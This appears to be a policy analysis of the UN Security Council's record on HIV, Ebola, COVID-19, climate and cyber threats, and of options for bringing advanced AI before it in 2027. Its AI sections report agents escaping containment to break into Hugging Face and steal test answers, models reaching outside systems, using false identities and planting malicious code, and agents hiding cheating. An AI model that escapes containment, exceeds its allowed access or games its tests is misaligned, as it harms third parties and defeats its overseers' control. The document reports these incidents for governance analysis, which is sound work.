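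Of these, 58 had gone beyond WHO's advice. Forty-three barred foreigners who had recently been in a country with widespread Ebola, and the other 15 imposed conditions such as quarantine or a medical certificate. The certificates were of doubtful value because a person can carry the virus for up to 21 days before falling ill, and a test may miss it even in the first days of symptoms.

Four governments on that list had voted for the resolution as Council members. Australia, Chad and Rwanda barred entry, and South Korea required quarantine. Australia's case is the most awkward. Its ambassador had explained to the Council why blanket restrictions made the epidemic harder to fight, but 40 days later its government stopped processing visas for citizens of the affected countries, while denying that this was a travel ban.

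The study covers a single period, so it cannot show how many countries lifted restrictions because the Council asked. Some may have, and the resolution may have helped keep a few airlines flying. But Liberia's incoming flights fell from 27 a week to six at one point, according to *Ebola*, and nearly a third of the countries studied were still ignoring WHO's advice six months after the vote.

Those governments had a reason for their travel restrictions. *Reduced Risk of Importing Ebola Virus Disease because of Travel Restrictions*, a modelling study, found that the restrictions lowered the risk of importing the disease. The Council was asking each government to accept a small extra risk at home so that doctors and supplies could reach West Africa, and a recommendation was a weak way to persuade them.

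### Ceasefires in 2020

António Guterres appealed for a global ceasefire on 23 March 2020. Eleven days later he said parties to conflicts in eleven countries had accepted it, but warned of a huge distance between declarations and deeds.

Several of the truces were short. Communist rebels in the Philippines stopped fighting in late March, citing Guterres's appeal, but ended their ceasefire on 30 April. In Colombia the ELN, a left-wing guerrilla group, observed a ceasefire for April and did not renew it. In Yemen the Saudi-led coalition announced a truce in April, but the fighting continued. These truces were all declared before the Council adopted resolution 2532 on 1 July, so any credit for them belongs to Guterres and the parties.

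Ceasefires are common in civil wars. The ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset lists 2,202 of them from 1989 to 2020, or about 17 every three months. To credit Council attention for ceasefires in 2020, an analyst would have to show that there were more than usual, that they reduced violence, and that armed groups declared them because of the virus and would not have done so anyway.

The clearest response to the resolution itself also came from Colombia. On 7 July the ELN cited it and offered the government a 90-day ceasefire, the length the Council had requested, but President Iván Duque refused. The Council had given the group an opening, but had nothing to offer or threaten that might have changed the government's answer.

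Elsewhere the resolution had no obvious effect. Armenia and Azerbaijan went to war in September, and war broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November. Libya's rival forces did sign a ceasefire in October, but their front line had been stalled since June and UN mediators had been working on a deal since before the pandemic.

The Council might have achieved more in April, when several armed groups were observing truces that outside pressure could have helped extend. By July, most of those truces had lapsed.

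### Climate work in missions

In climate security, most of the measurable change is in what the Council writes and discusses, and even the amount of discussion can fall. Security Council Report counted three open debates and one Arria-formula meeting on the subject in 2021, but only one formal meeting and two Arria-formula meetings in 2022.

UN missions have changed their behavior somewhat. The mission in Somalia appointed a climate security adviser in 2020, and other missions later did the same. An adviser can brief the head of a mission on where drought is likely to push herders into farmland, or bring UN agencies and ministries together to plan for floods. Advisers do not usually control the money for wells, roads or flood defenses, so their influence depends on whether others act on their advice.

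South Sudan shows how hard it is to link the Council's wording to help on the ground. In March 2022 the Council told the mission there to carry out "gender-sensitive risk assessments on the adverse effects of climate change". The task was part of the mission's work to create good conditions for humanitarian aid, according to Security Council Report. By then the country had suffered several years of extreme flooding, and UN engineers from Pakistan were already building and repairing dykes around Bentiu, a northern town with a large camp for displaced people. The dykes kept water out of the camp and helped keep the airstrip open for aid flights.

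Here peacekeepers did protect people from a climate-related danger. But the engineers had started the work in 2021, before the Council gave the mission its new task, and the mission could justify it under its older duties to protect civilians and help aid get through. The climate clause therefore did not start the work, though it may have made such work easier to defend and fund later.

It is even harder to tell whether any of this has prevented violence. An adviser who helps two communities agree on a grazing route may well prevent a fight, but there is no record of fights that didn't happen. Kyed and Chambers also list funding cuts among the new strains on this work, and climate staff are easy to cut when a mission has to shrink.

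### Cyberattacks after the debates

It is hard to name a government that changed its conduct in cyberspace because of a Council meeting. In February 2022, eight months after Estonia's debate, a cyberattack on a satellite network cut off users in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe as Russia began its invasion. Britain, the European Union and the United States blamed Russia. In February 2025, eight months after South Korea's debate, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, and the FBI said North Korea was responsible.

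The debates may still have had some effect despite these cases. A government that decides against an attack has no reason to announce it, so restraint would be very hard to detect. But the Council agreed on no text and created no penalty, and the two states that other members accused most often had little reason to stop.

The most visible institutional change came after Russia used its veto in 2024 to end the UN expert panel on North Korea. Eleven governments then set up their own team to monitor sanctions violations, including cyber thefts. The team continues some of the panel's work but lacks the authority of a UN body.

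### Harms blamed on security language

Critics such as Stefan Elbe worried that calling a disease a security threat would encourage coercion, divert money and bring in soldiers. Some evidence supports each of these worries, but it is often as hard to prove that the Council caused the harm as to prove that it did any good.

Coercion and stigma are best documented for HIV. Eight months after resolution 1308, Eritrea asked the Council to have UN peacekeepers on its territory screened, according to Chatham House's *UN Peacekeepers and HIV/AIDS* (2001). Eritrea denied that this was discriminatory, on the grounds that it routinely tested its own army. In the Haiti survey of 2007, 95 percent of peacekeepers had been tested before deployment, and almost half of those tested had received no counselling. Only 11 of 34 countries surveyed for the 2011 UNAIDS review deployed soldiers known to have HIV,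 although UN policy was to judge soldiers on their fitness for duty.

The Council had asked for voluntary and confidential testing, so these practices went against its advice. Some armies tested their recruits long before 2000. But the Council's attention made HIV in peacekeeping forces more prominent. Contributing governments also wanted to avoid the cost of bringing sick soldiers home.

Britain gave Sierra Leone $478 million for Ebola between 2010 and 2019 and $164 million for reproductive, maternal and newborn health, according to *Did aid to the Ebola crisis divert aid for reproductive, maternal*. These totals do not show that mothers and babies would have received more if less had gone to Ebola, because much of the emergency funding might otherwise not have gone to health at all.

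Brazil made a similar complaint about climate finance at an Arria-formula meeting in March 2022. According to Security Council Report, Brazil said the Council's climate mandates could draw scarce funds away from developing countries without conflicts. This could happen in future, but donors were giving so little to the most fragile countries that the Council can hardly have redirected much.

The concern about soldiers is better founded. Some scholars saw the American deployment to Liberia as militarizing humanitarian aid, according to *Coincident polio and Ebola crises expose similar fault lines*. *In the Line of Duty* goes further and argues that the UN appeared to invite governments to combine armed enforcement with health care. But Médecins Sans Frontières had asked for military help, and the American troops mostly built facilities and trained health workers. The worst use of force in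 Liberia's epidemic, the shooting in West Point, happened a month before the Council acted.

The Congolese epidemic of 2018 to 2020 is the more serious case. Responders paid Congolese soldiers and police for protection, reportedly $10 a day each, far above their normal wages. *Moving humanitarian-military relations forward* describes how the payments fed a local belief that Ebola was a business. One resident said of the security forces that "they ate the Ebola money". The study also found that people in affected communities did not view UN peacekeepers favorably.

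In October 2018 the Council demanded safe access for health workers, who did need protection. It did not tell anyone to pay soldiers in cash. The attacks continued despite the demand, and in November 2019 armed men killed four people working on the response. Armed escorts may have made some health workers safer while making patients more afraid of them, and researchers cannot easily separate those effects.

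### Grades for the five episodes

The grades below are for changes that can reasonably be credited to the Council, so a low grade for results does not mean the problem got worse. "Unknown" means the available evidence is insufficient to judge.

| Episode | Output | Behavior | Results | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS | High: two resolutions and regular reports | Moderate: more training and testing in UN missions, after a slow start | Unknown: no baseline for infections | High on services; low on infections |
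| Ebola, 2014 | High: a threat determination and detailed requests | Mixed: more political support and probably more aid, but 58 countries exceeded WHO's travel advice | Probably some help in ending the epidemic, of unknown size | Moderate on aid; fairly high on travel; low on cases |
| COVID-19 | Moderate: two resolutions, the first very late | Low: one clear ceasefire offer, which the other side refused | No visible reduction in fighting | Fairly high that there was no general ceasefire; low on individual truces |
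| Climate change | Moderate: many mandate clauses but no general resolution | Low to moderate: advisers and risk assessments in some missions | Unknown: prevented violence leaves little trace | Moderate on staff; very low on violence |
| Cybersecurity | Low: meetings but no agreed text on the subject | None visible | None visible | Moderate, because restraint would be secret |

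## How advanced AI compares with the earlier threats

The Security Council has treated advanced AI much as it has treated cybersecurity, and has gone about as far. *Aware but Unwired*, an analysis from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports that the Council has debated AI repeatedly and issued statements. As of early December 2026, the Council does not appear to have adopted a resolution devoted to AI.

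Britain convened the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. The Council listed it under "Maintenance of international peace and security", the same broad agenda item that Estonia used for its cyber debate. The United States convened the second meeting in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea made AI the subject of the signature event of its presidency in September 2025. On 2 September 2026, members also held an informal interactive dialogue on AI, an unusual format for a general subject.

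### The briefing of 23 September 2026

France, which held the presidency that month, convened a ministerial briefing on frontier AI, the most advanced models available. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

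The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting and explained his reasons a month later in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). From 9 to 13 July, models built by the American company OpenAI had got past the barriers meant to keep them off the internet and broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the exercise they were working on. They were running as agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the models over five days. Another American company, Anthropic, had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached outside systems during similar tests. Barrot added that it would be naive to think governments knew about every incident.

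France made two arguments for a Council role. Barrot argued that a model acting outside the limits its designers intended is a real threat. France also argued that AI makes dual-use expertise, knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. The second argument has a firmer legal basis because of the 1992 summit statement and resolution 1540 on weapons proliferation, whereas no comparable precedent exists for software that its developer no longer controls.

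Lewis Brown, the ambassador of Liberia, an elected Council member, went further than France. He said that "any technology that impacts war-fighting, sovereignty, and geopolitical stability" was within the Council's purview, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). That test would also cover satellites and most of telecommunications, so it is open to Egypt's 2007 complaint about a mandate without limits.

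### What the four briefers asked for

Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the scientific panel on AI that the General Assembly created in 2025. He told members that AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists the three dangers he named: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

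Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. He asked for common standards for measuring what models can do and secure channels for governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure to share newly discovered vulnerabilities.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to verify each other's commitments and global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. The ban would be the easiest of these to adopt and would probably change the least, because a treaty has banned biological weapons since 1975.

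Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in. He asked that companies be required to share full records of what their agents do. He considered the biggest risk to be unequal access to powerful AI, both between attackers and defenders and between a few countries and everyone else. He also warned against science-fiction imagery, which Barrot used at the same meeting when he compared the state of AI to HAL 9000, the runaway computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

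All four wanted better reporting of incidents. They agreed less about why companies keep taking the risk. Bengio rejected the argument that competition leaves companies no choice. He said they had claimed they would slow down if they could, and that they can.

### How the permanent members responded

The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the company heads were right to tell governments that preventing disaster "cannot be left to them". He promised to put AI at the center of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global safety standards (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk*). This was more ambitious than Britain's position at the 2025 debate, when David Lammy told members that the only way forward was "resilience", according to the United Nations summary.

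Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, spoke for the United States. He said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to "constrain it with new global governance structure". He did not object to the meeting, but warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against major powers using AI to pursue "digital hegemony" and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity". China also wanted public oversight of technology companies and more open-source cooperation, in which developers publish their models for others to use.

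Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that humans must keep control of AI but said each state should choose its own controls. He wanted any dialogue to be inclusive, based on consensus and conducted between governments, as Shang and Tan (2026) reported in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Xinhua article. Russia takes a similar position on cybersecurity. His insistence on dialogue between governments may also have been aimed at the three chief executives France had invited.

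The meeting does not seem to have produced an agreed text.

### AI and the five episodes, criterion by criterion

The table describes each subject as it stood when the Council dealt with it.

| Criterion | HIV/AIDS | Ebola, 2014 | COVID-19 | Climate change | Cyberattacks | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Millions dead | About 2,500 dead | Over 500,000 dead | Floods and droughts; weak link to war | Disrupted services, theft | Break-ins; worse harm mostly forecast |
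| Affected state asks for help | Some African support | Three presidents | No single state | Small islands, Niger | Georgia | None known |
| Link to Council work | Peacekeepers | Mission in Liberia | Ceasefires, missions | Missions in Africa | North Korea sanctions | Weapons proliferation, cyberattacks |
| Attribution | Not needed | Not needed | Blocked a text for months | Emissions known, blame disputed | Hard | Easy if the developer admits it |
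| Rival forum | UNAIDS and others | WHO | WHO | UNFCCC | General Assembly groups | New General Assembly bodies |
| Permanent members produce the risk | No | No | US blamed China | Yes, with many others | Accused of it | Yes, mainly China and the US |
| Private companies | Set drug prices | Airlines | Vaccine makers | Energy producers | Victims and defenders | Build the systems |
| Speed of change | Years | Weeks | Weeks | Decades | Hours to months | Months |

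### Harm, and a state that asks for help

An AI agent can cross a border as easily as a virus can. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed on the day of the briefing that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June. Bengio told the Council that no member could contain the danger alone, and health officials say the same about epidemics.

The Ebola resolution passed after thousands of people had died, whereas the summer's AI incidents harmed computer systems and data. Some deaths have involved AI. Borenstein and Peltz quote Kentaro Toyama, an information technology professor, on a Russian drone that killed three Ukrainians in August after seemingly choosing its own target. But an army chose to use that weapon, so the case is weak evidence about systems that escape human control.

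A developer can also switch off an agent running on its own computers, which no health ministry can do with a virus. The developer would lose this control if the agent copied itself elsewhere, and it has no such control over models that anyone can download.

Supporters of early action can reply that nobody should wait for a disaster before dealing with this kind of risk, and that the Council acted on proliferation without waiting for a terrorist nuclear attack. A skeptic could cite the British government's own AI Security Institute. In a letter of 29 November, the institute told the prime minister that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development, but it called how far this would go "highly uncertain", according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. This evidence justifies an investigation, but it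 is much weaker than what the Council knew about Ebola.

No government appears to have asked the Council for help with an AI incident. Australia had been a victim, but the company was American, and Australia depends on the United States for its defense. France also had a claim, because Barrot describes Hugging Face as Franco-American. Even a formal request might achieve less than it did during the Ebola outbreak in 2014, when the Council wanted help to reach the countries that had asked for it. Most measures on frontier AI would apply where companies develop it, so the consent of the United States and China matters most.

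### A link to work the Council already does

Advanced AI has many links to the Council's existing work. North Korea pays for weapons partly through cyber theft, terrorists might use an AI model to help make a pathogen, and armies in wars on the Council's agenda are using AI to select targets. Secretary-General António Guterres raised the use of AI in targeting at a Council debate on 24 November, and warned that connecting AI to nuclear command systems would be "a recipe for catastrophe", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

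All of these concern people who use AI to do harm, and not the new subject in September, an AI system that acts against its developer's wishes. A sponsor who narrowed the subject to AI in weapons or terrorism, as Holbrooke narrowed AIDS to peacekeepers, would have a much better chance of getting a text adopted. That text would probably leave out loss of control, just as resolution 1308 left out most people with HIV.

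Cybersecurity is the earlier threat most closely linked to loss of control, because what the July agents did would have been a serious cyberattack if people had done it. But the Council has no agreed text on cybersecurity either.

### Attribution and dual use

The summer's AI cases were easier to attribute than cyberattacks like those on Georgia, because OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged what their models had done.

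However, that depends on companies noticing what happened and admitting it. About three months passed between the Australian intrusion and Albanese's disclosure. A criminal who uses a downloaded model to attack a hospital will not disclose it, and identifying that person would be at least as hard as in any other cyberattack.

It may be unclear who is responsible for an incident even when everyone knows which model was involved. Barrot cited an incident in which Claude models used false identities while trying to plant malicious code. This seems to be the July test that the UK AI Security Institute described in October. The institute, a British government body, was running a model built by an American company, and neither government had ordered an attack.

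A government that did not order an attack may still have a legal duty to act on harmful activity from its own territory. The American ambassador cited this duty in 2021, and other governments could cite it against the United States if AI agents from American companies kept breaking into foreign systems.

AI also shares the dual-use problem with cyber tools. According to an earlier version of the Reuters story (2026), Delangue told members that Hugging Face had defended itself with a Chinese AI model because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones. Rules that made every model refuse hacking tasks could therefore have made it harder for Hugging Face to defend itself. The threats differ in intent, because a cyberattack normally has a person behind it who can be deterred or punished, whereas the July agents were trying to pass a test.

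### Rival forums

The General Assembly already has two bodies for AI, Bengio's scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue, launched in September 2025, is a yearly meeting of governments and others that starts in Geneva in 2026, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Opponents of Council action on AI can use these bodies as India and Russia used the UNFCCC, to argue that a forum open to every state is already dealing with the subject. Guterres's November speech helps that argument, since he told Council members that governments should use both bodies to build cooperation.

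The UN's AI bodies are much weaker rivals to the Security Council than the UNFCCC was. By 2007 governments had been negotiating under that treaty for more than a decade, while the AI bodies are new and cannot bind anyone. The General Assembly's first meeting for the Dialogue also left out military AI, which the Council had discussed the day before, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. A sponsor can point to that gap, but it would be harder to claim that the Council is the only alternative, because the G20, a US–China arrangement on AI incidents and coalitions of like-minded states are also options.

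### Permanent members as producers of the risk

On this criterion, AI is closest to climate change. The United States and China lead AI development and can veto any rule that would limit it, just as large emitters can veto rules on emissions. Their companies expect to profit from the technology, while people elsewhere share the risk.

AI differs from the earlier threats because it has few producers, which could make Council action easier or harder. China and the United States could do a great deal about frontier AI between them, whereas no two governments could solve climate change, because every country emits greenhouse gases. If the two agreed on a safety measure, the Council could endorse it quickly. If they disagreed, broad support from other countries would probably matter as little as the 113 co-sponsors of the climate draft resolution did in 2021.

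COVID-19 is the better guide to how blame might affect a negotiation. The models that escaped in the summer of 2026 were American, so a resolution describing those incidents in detail would put the United States in roughly the position China was in over Wuhan. Barrot used the word "accidents", which does not accuse any government.

### Companies and the speed of change

The Council has dealt with private companies before. It asked airlines to keep flying to West Africa in 2014, and hospital and software executives have briefed it on cyberattacks. But a few companies hold more of the knowledge about the threat from advanced AI than companies held about any of the five earlier threats. Governments need these companies' help to find out what the newest models can do, and the Council can bind only the states that regulate the companies, not the companies themselves.

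Industries rarely ask for international safeguards on their own products, and the AI companies' request removes one common excuse for inaction. The companies also have a stake in what those safeguards would be. Strict testing could be easier for OpenAI and Anthropic than for smaller competitors, and Delangue's call for open-source AI suits his company, which hosts open models. Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect the warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the behavior. Guterres compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, where governments had held the makers to account.

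Speed is also a problem for the Council. France held its briefing 72 days after the break-in at Hugging Face ended, which is quick for a ministerial meeting but slower than the Council's response to Ebola, when it adopted a resolution 41 days after WHO's emergency declaration. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* argues that AI evolves "faster than diplomatic consensus can form". A clause that set limits by reference to today's best models might be out of date before UN officials had written their first report on it, whereas a clause on drought around Lake Chad was still accurate years later.

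This is a stronger argument against detailed technical rules than against Council action in general. Members can adopt a text within days when they agree, and a principle such as human control over AI does not depend on the latest model. On 30 November, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on nations to unite around that principle (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

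### How the line-up has changed since the climate veto

In 2021 the United States voted for the draft resolution on climate, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. On AI in 2026, the United States is the permanent member most openly opposed to global governance, while China asks for more of it. France and Britain wanted international action on both issues, and Russia still prefers to leave decisions to individual states.

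The American position changed with the presidency, as it has on climate. The Biden administration convened the Council's second formal meeting on AI in December 2024. Nine months later, Kratsios told the Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to control AI. He said much the same at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). But by October the Trump administration had what the Center on International Cooperation called a narrow deal with China on AI incidents.

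China's support for global governance does not mean it would support a Council role. On cybersecurity, it wanted all states to take part equally in making the rules, and Fu's description of AI as a shared asset fits the General Assembly at least as well as the Council. China also has an obvious interest in rules that would restrain the country ahead of it in AI. A sponsor of a Council resolution would therefore face a possible American veto as well as a Russian one, and could not assume that China would vote in favor.

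## Options for bringing advanced AI to the Council

A government that wants the Council to act on advanced AI in 2027 should expect the United States and Russia to oppose a general resolution. It still has four options, and can pursue several at once: a narrow text tied to work the Council already does, a text prepared in advance for a serious incident, AI clauses in texts on particular countries, and meetings with no negotiated outcome.

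### The votes in 2027

Austria, Kyrgyzstan, Portugal, Trinidad and Tobago, and Zimbabwe will join the Council on 1 January 2027 (United Nations, *General Assembly Elects Austria, Kyrgyzstan, Portugal, Trinidad and Tobago, Zimbabwe*, 2026). Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Latvia and Liberia will serve until the end of 2027 (United Nations, *Five countries elected to serve on UN Security Council*, 2025).

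Some of the most active supporters of a Council role on AI are leaving the Council. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes a joint statement of 31 December 2025 in which Slovenia, Denmark, France and Greece promised to "remain seized of the implications of AI" for the Council's mandate. In 2027 France will be the only one of the four with a seat.

Most of the positions in the table come from Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) and, for the incoming members, its *Security Council Elections 2026* (2026). The last two columns are guesses.

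| Member | What it has said or done | Guess: text on misuse by terrorists | Guess: general text on loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Convened the September 2026 briefing | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Convened the first AI meeting in 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| China | Asked the Council in 2025 to give priority to misuse by terrorists and criminals | Yes | Yes or abstain |
| Russia | Questioned whether AI as a broad subject is within the Council's mandate | Yes, after edits | No (veto) |
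| United States | Rejects global governance of AI | Yes, if it puts no duties on developers | No (veto) |
| Liberia | Argued for a very broad Council role | Yes | Yes |
| Trinidad and Tobago | Made AI and security one of three campaign priorities | Yes | Yes |
| Portugal | Campaigned on technology and security, including cyber | Yes | Probably yes |
| Austria | Campaigned on regulating new weapons technologies | Yes | Probably yes |
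| Latvia | Co-sponsored a 2025 meeting on commercial spyware | Yes | Probably yes |
| Bahrain, Colombia, DR Congo | No known position on a Council role | Probably yes | Undecided |
| Kyrgyzstan, Zimbabwe | Did not list AI as a campaign priority | Probably yes | Probably abstain |

A general text on loss of control could start with about seven votes: France, the United Kingdom, Liberia, Trinidad and Tobago, Portugal, Austria and Latvia. The sponsor would need two more votes from among China, Bahrain, Colombia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Getting them is achievable but would not prevent a veto. A text on terrorists' use of AI could plausibly pass unanimously.

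No 2027 member has promised to vote for any text, and a member's interest in AI is only weak evidence of how it would vote on particular wording.

### What "Aware but Unwired" recommends

In *Aware but Unwired*, published on 9 September 2026, New York University's Center on International Cooperation argues that the Council knows about AI but has few ways to act on what it knows. The report lists five gaps:

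- The Council has no structured access to technical expertise on AI risks.
- It does not consistently consider AI in its work on particular countries.
- Its existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible when AI causes harm.
- It has hardly worked out when AI could amount to a threat to the peace under Article 39.
- It lags behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as mediation and monitoring sanctions.

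The gap on Article 39 matters most for a sponsor that wants binding measures, because "AI" could mean several different threats. If a terrorist group used a model to make a pathogen, the Council could rely on its existing decisions on terrorism and weapons proliferation. If an AI agent shut down hospitals in several countries, the Council could treat the scale of the harm as the threat, as it did with Ebola. Calling the technology itself a threat would be much harder, because the Council would be describing legal commercial work in the United States and China as a danger to peace.

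The Center recommends adapting the Council's existing tools. It suggests regular briefings on AI, more attention to AI in country analysis, and greater use of expert panels to monitor violations that involve technology. It argues that a new body or agenda item would require more agreement among the permanent members than now exists.

A new AI body with its own staff and mandate would be hard to establish because the Council would normally create it by resolution, which any permanent member can veto. A new agenda item would be easier to add, since no member can veto it. But a separate item would bring its sponsor little benefit, because Council presidents can already hold AI meetings under "Maintenance of international peace and security".

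Council members have since begun to fill the gap in expertise. An informal expert group on technology, peace and security first met on 18 November 2026, according to Global Issues. Security Council Report had proposed such a group in March, citing the expert group on climate as a precedent.

### A narrow text tied to existing work

Holbrooke got a resolution on AIDS by limiting it to peacekeepers. The closest equivalent for AI is a clause on terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, because no permanent member wants to be seen defending either.

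The Council could add AI to its existing language on weapons proliferation. In resolution 2663 of 2022, it expressed grave concern that non-state groups might use "the rapid advances in science, technology and international commerce" to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A sponsor could propose adding "including artificial intelligence" after "technology". The same resolution provides for a full review, by the end of 2027, of resolution 1540, on keeping such weapons from non-state groups. That review would be a natural occasion to propose the change.

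The Council could also take up AI in June 2027, when it is due to renew the mandate of the team that monitors sanctions on Islamic State and Al-Qaida. The team has reported that Al-Shabaab used AI to translate its messages, and that Islamic State experimented with AI-generated documents to get past identity checks. When the Council last renewed the mandate, in 2024, it expressed concern about terrorists' use of "other new and emerging technologies". Naming AI would be a small step, and the Council could also ask the team to report on it regularly.

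Morocco went further in 2025, suggesting that the Council consider an approach like resolution 1540 for AI capabilities in the hands of non-state groups. If this meant requiring every state to control access to dangerous models, governments would have to decide which models companies may publish. The United States would probably see that as unwelcome global governance, and China, which wants more open-source cooperation, might also dislike it.

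Peacekeeping is a weaker route to the Council for advanced AI than it was for AIDS. A disinformation campaign in Lebanon in December 2022 preceded an attack that killed a UN peacekeeper, and AI makes such campaigns cheaper, so countries that contribute troops have a reason to care. But Russia has argued that a special committee of the General Assembly should deal with new technology in peacekeeping.

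A sponsor should also avoid attaching a popular clause to an unpopular text. In May 2022, an American draft resolution on North Korea asked states to stop North Koreans from using their territory for cyberattacks that helped evade sanctions. This clause seems to have had strong support in the negotiations, but China and Russia vetoed the draft, although the other thirteen members voted for it.

Russia is the most likely to object to a narrow text, though it would probably settle for edits. The United States would become the main obstacle if the text put duties on AI developers. The sponsor will have failed if negotiators cut "artificial intelligence" and leave only "new technologies", or if they keep the phrase but require nobody to report on AI. Even a fully successful text would not cover AI systems that act against their developers' wishes.

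### A text prepared for a serious incident

The Ebola resolution took less than three days from first draft to vote, but the Council acted almost six months after laboratories confirmed the virus. A government that expects a serious AI incident could save time by preparing a draft now with two or three partners, leaving blanks for the place and scale of the harm.

The partners would first need to agree on what counts as serious. One workable test is that an AI system outside its developer's control has caused deaths or disrupted essential services in more than one country, and that at least one affected government wants help. The incidents of summer 2026 would not have met that test.

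If an incident met the test, the affected government would write to the Council under Article 35 and a member would request an urgent meeting. The draft resolution would determine that the extent of the incident in the named countries is a threat to international peace and security. It would call on states to help find and shut down copies of the system, and to give the affected governments the developer's technical records. It would not name the developer. If a permanent member refused the word "threat", the draft would use "likely to endanger" instead.

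The Council has already held one comparable meeting. In September 2024, after thousands of pagers exploded in Lebanon, its government wrote to the Council accusing Israel of a "large-scale cyberattack". Algeria requested a briefing, which the Council held under an existing agenda item on the Middle East. According to Security Council Report, Russia told members that the international community was "not powerless" and urged Lebanon to use a directory of national contacts for cyber incidents, which governments had set up through the General Assembly. Russia, the main opponent of a Council role on cybersecurity, was therefore willing to discuss a dramatic incident there, although nobody was accusing Russia in this case.

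More than 120 countries had joined that directory by October 2025. A resolution on an AI incident could ask governments to use it. This would also address the complaint that the Council was duplicating the Assembly's work.

The General Assembly's scientific panel on AI could provide evidence. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the panel described in September 2026 how OpenAI's agents had coordinated the July break-in at Hugging Face through an unauthorized message board. That was about two months after the break-in, too slow for an emergency resolution, but the panel could agree in advance to produce a short factual summary within days of an incident.

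After an AI disaster, a Council resolution should easily get the nine votes it needs. The permanent member whose company built the system would probably be the one to block it, and at present that is most likely the United States. It might still accept a resolution that treated the event as an accident and asked for help. If members are arguing after a week about whose fault it was, as they did over COVID-19, the negotiations are failing. An earlier sign of failure would be that no affected government will ask for help, perhaps because it depends on the developer's home country.

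This option covers loss of control directly, but it does nothing to prevent the first disaster.

### AI clauses in country and regional texts

Climate language spread because penholders copied one clause from text to text, and no permanent member was willing to veto a whole mandate over it. The same method could work for AI, with the new expert group briefing members about a month before each mandate is renewed.

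In a clause modelled on the Lake Chad paragraph, the Council would recognize that AI-generated falsehoods and increasingly autonomous weapons, among other factors, are harming stability in the country concerned. It would ask the UN mission to assess those risks and the Secretary-General to report on them.

The Democratic Republic of the Congo is a good place to start. It hosts UN peacekeepers and will be on the Council throughout 2027, so it could itself ask for the clause, though whether its government would want it is unknown. In July 2022, growing hostility to the UN mission there, much of it online, coincided with violent protests in which civilians and peacekeepers died. About 400 UN vehicles could not move because of the danger.

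Earlier negotiations show why a sponsor should seek language on AI one text at a time. In October 2024 the Council adopted a presidential statement, proposed by Switzerland, on how science affects peace and security. Early drafts mentioned expert advice and encouraged the Secretary-General to cover scientific advances in his reports on particular countries. Members removed both provisions, and even the word "anticipate". A clause in a mandate is harder to block than a presidential statement, as with climate language.

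Penholders can also weaken existing language. In its 2024 resolution on the mission in South Sudan, the Council called on all parties to refrain from "misinformation and disinformation campaigns" against the mission. A year later, the Council referred instead to "false and falsified information". The United States drafts the texts on South Sudan, and the change came after Donald Trump returned to office, so his administration probably wanted it.

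The United States is therefore the most likely to block clauses in texts it drafts itself, and Russia or China in other texts. Most mandates should still get the nine votes they need, with a few abstentions. A sponsor should count the effort as failing if the clauses end up in the preamble or if missions get no staff to write the assessments. The number of clauses is a poor measure of success, as it was for climate change.

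Clauses like these would mostly concern propaganda, drones and targeting in existing wars. Diplomats and UN staff might learn something about AI from them, but the clauses would hardly affect how companies build frontier models.

### Meetings without a negotiated outcome

Governments have used this approach most often for AI. Between July 2023 and November 2026, Council members held at least eight meetings entirely or largely about it: three briefings, two open debates, two Arria-formula meetings and an informal interactive dialogue.

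Closed dialogues and open debates suit different purposes. The informal dialogue of 2 September 2026 was closed and dealt with practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts. Members who fear new rules could take part without appearing to accept any. The open debate of 24 November, held during Latvia's presidency, also covered conflict resolution, but it let states outside the Council speak and gave Secretary-General António Guterres a public platform.

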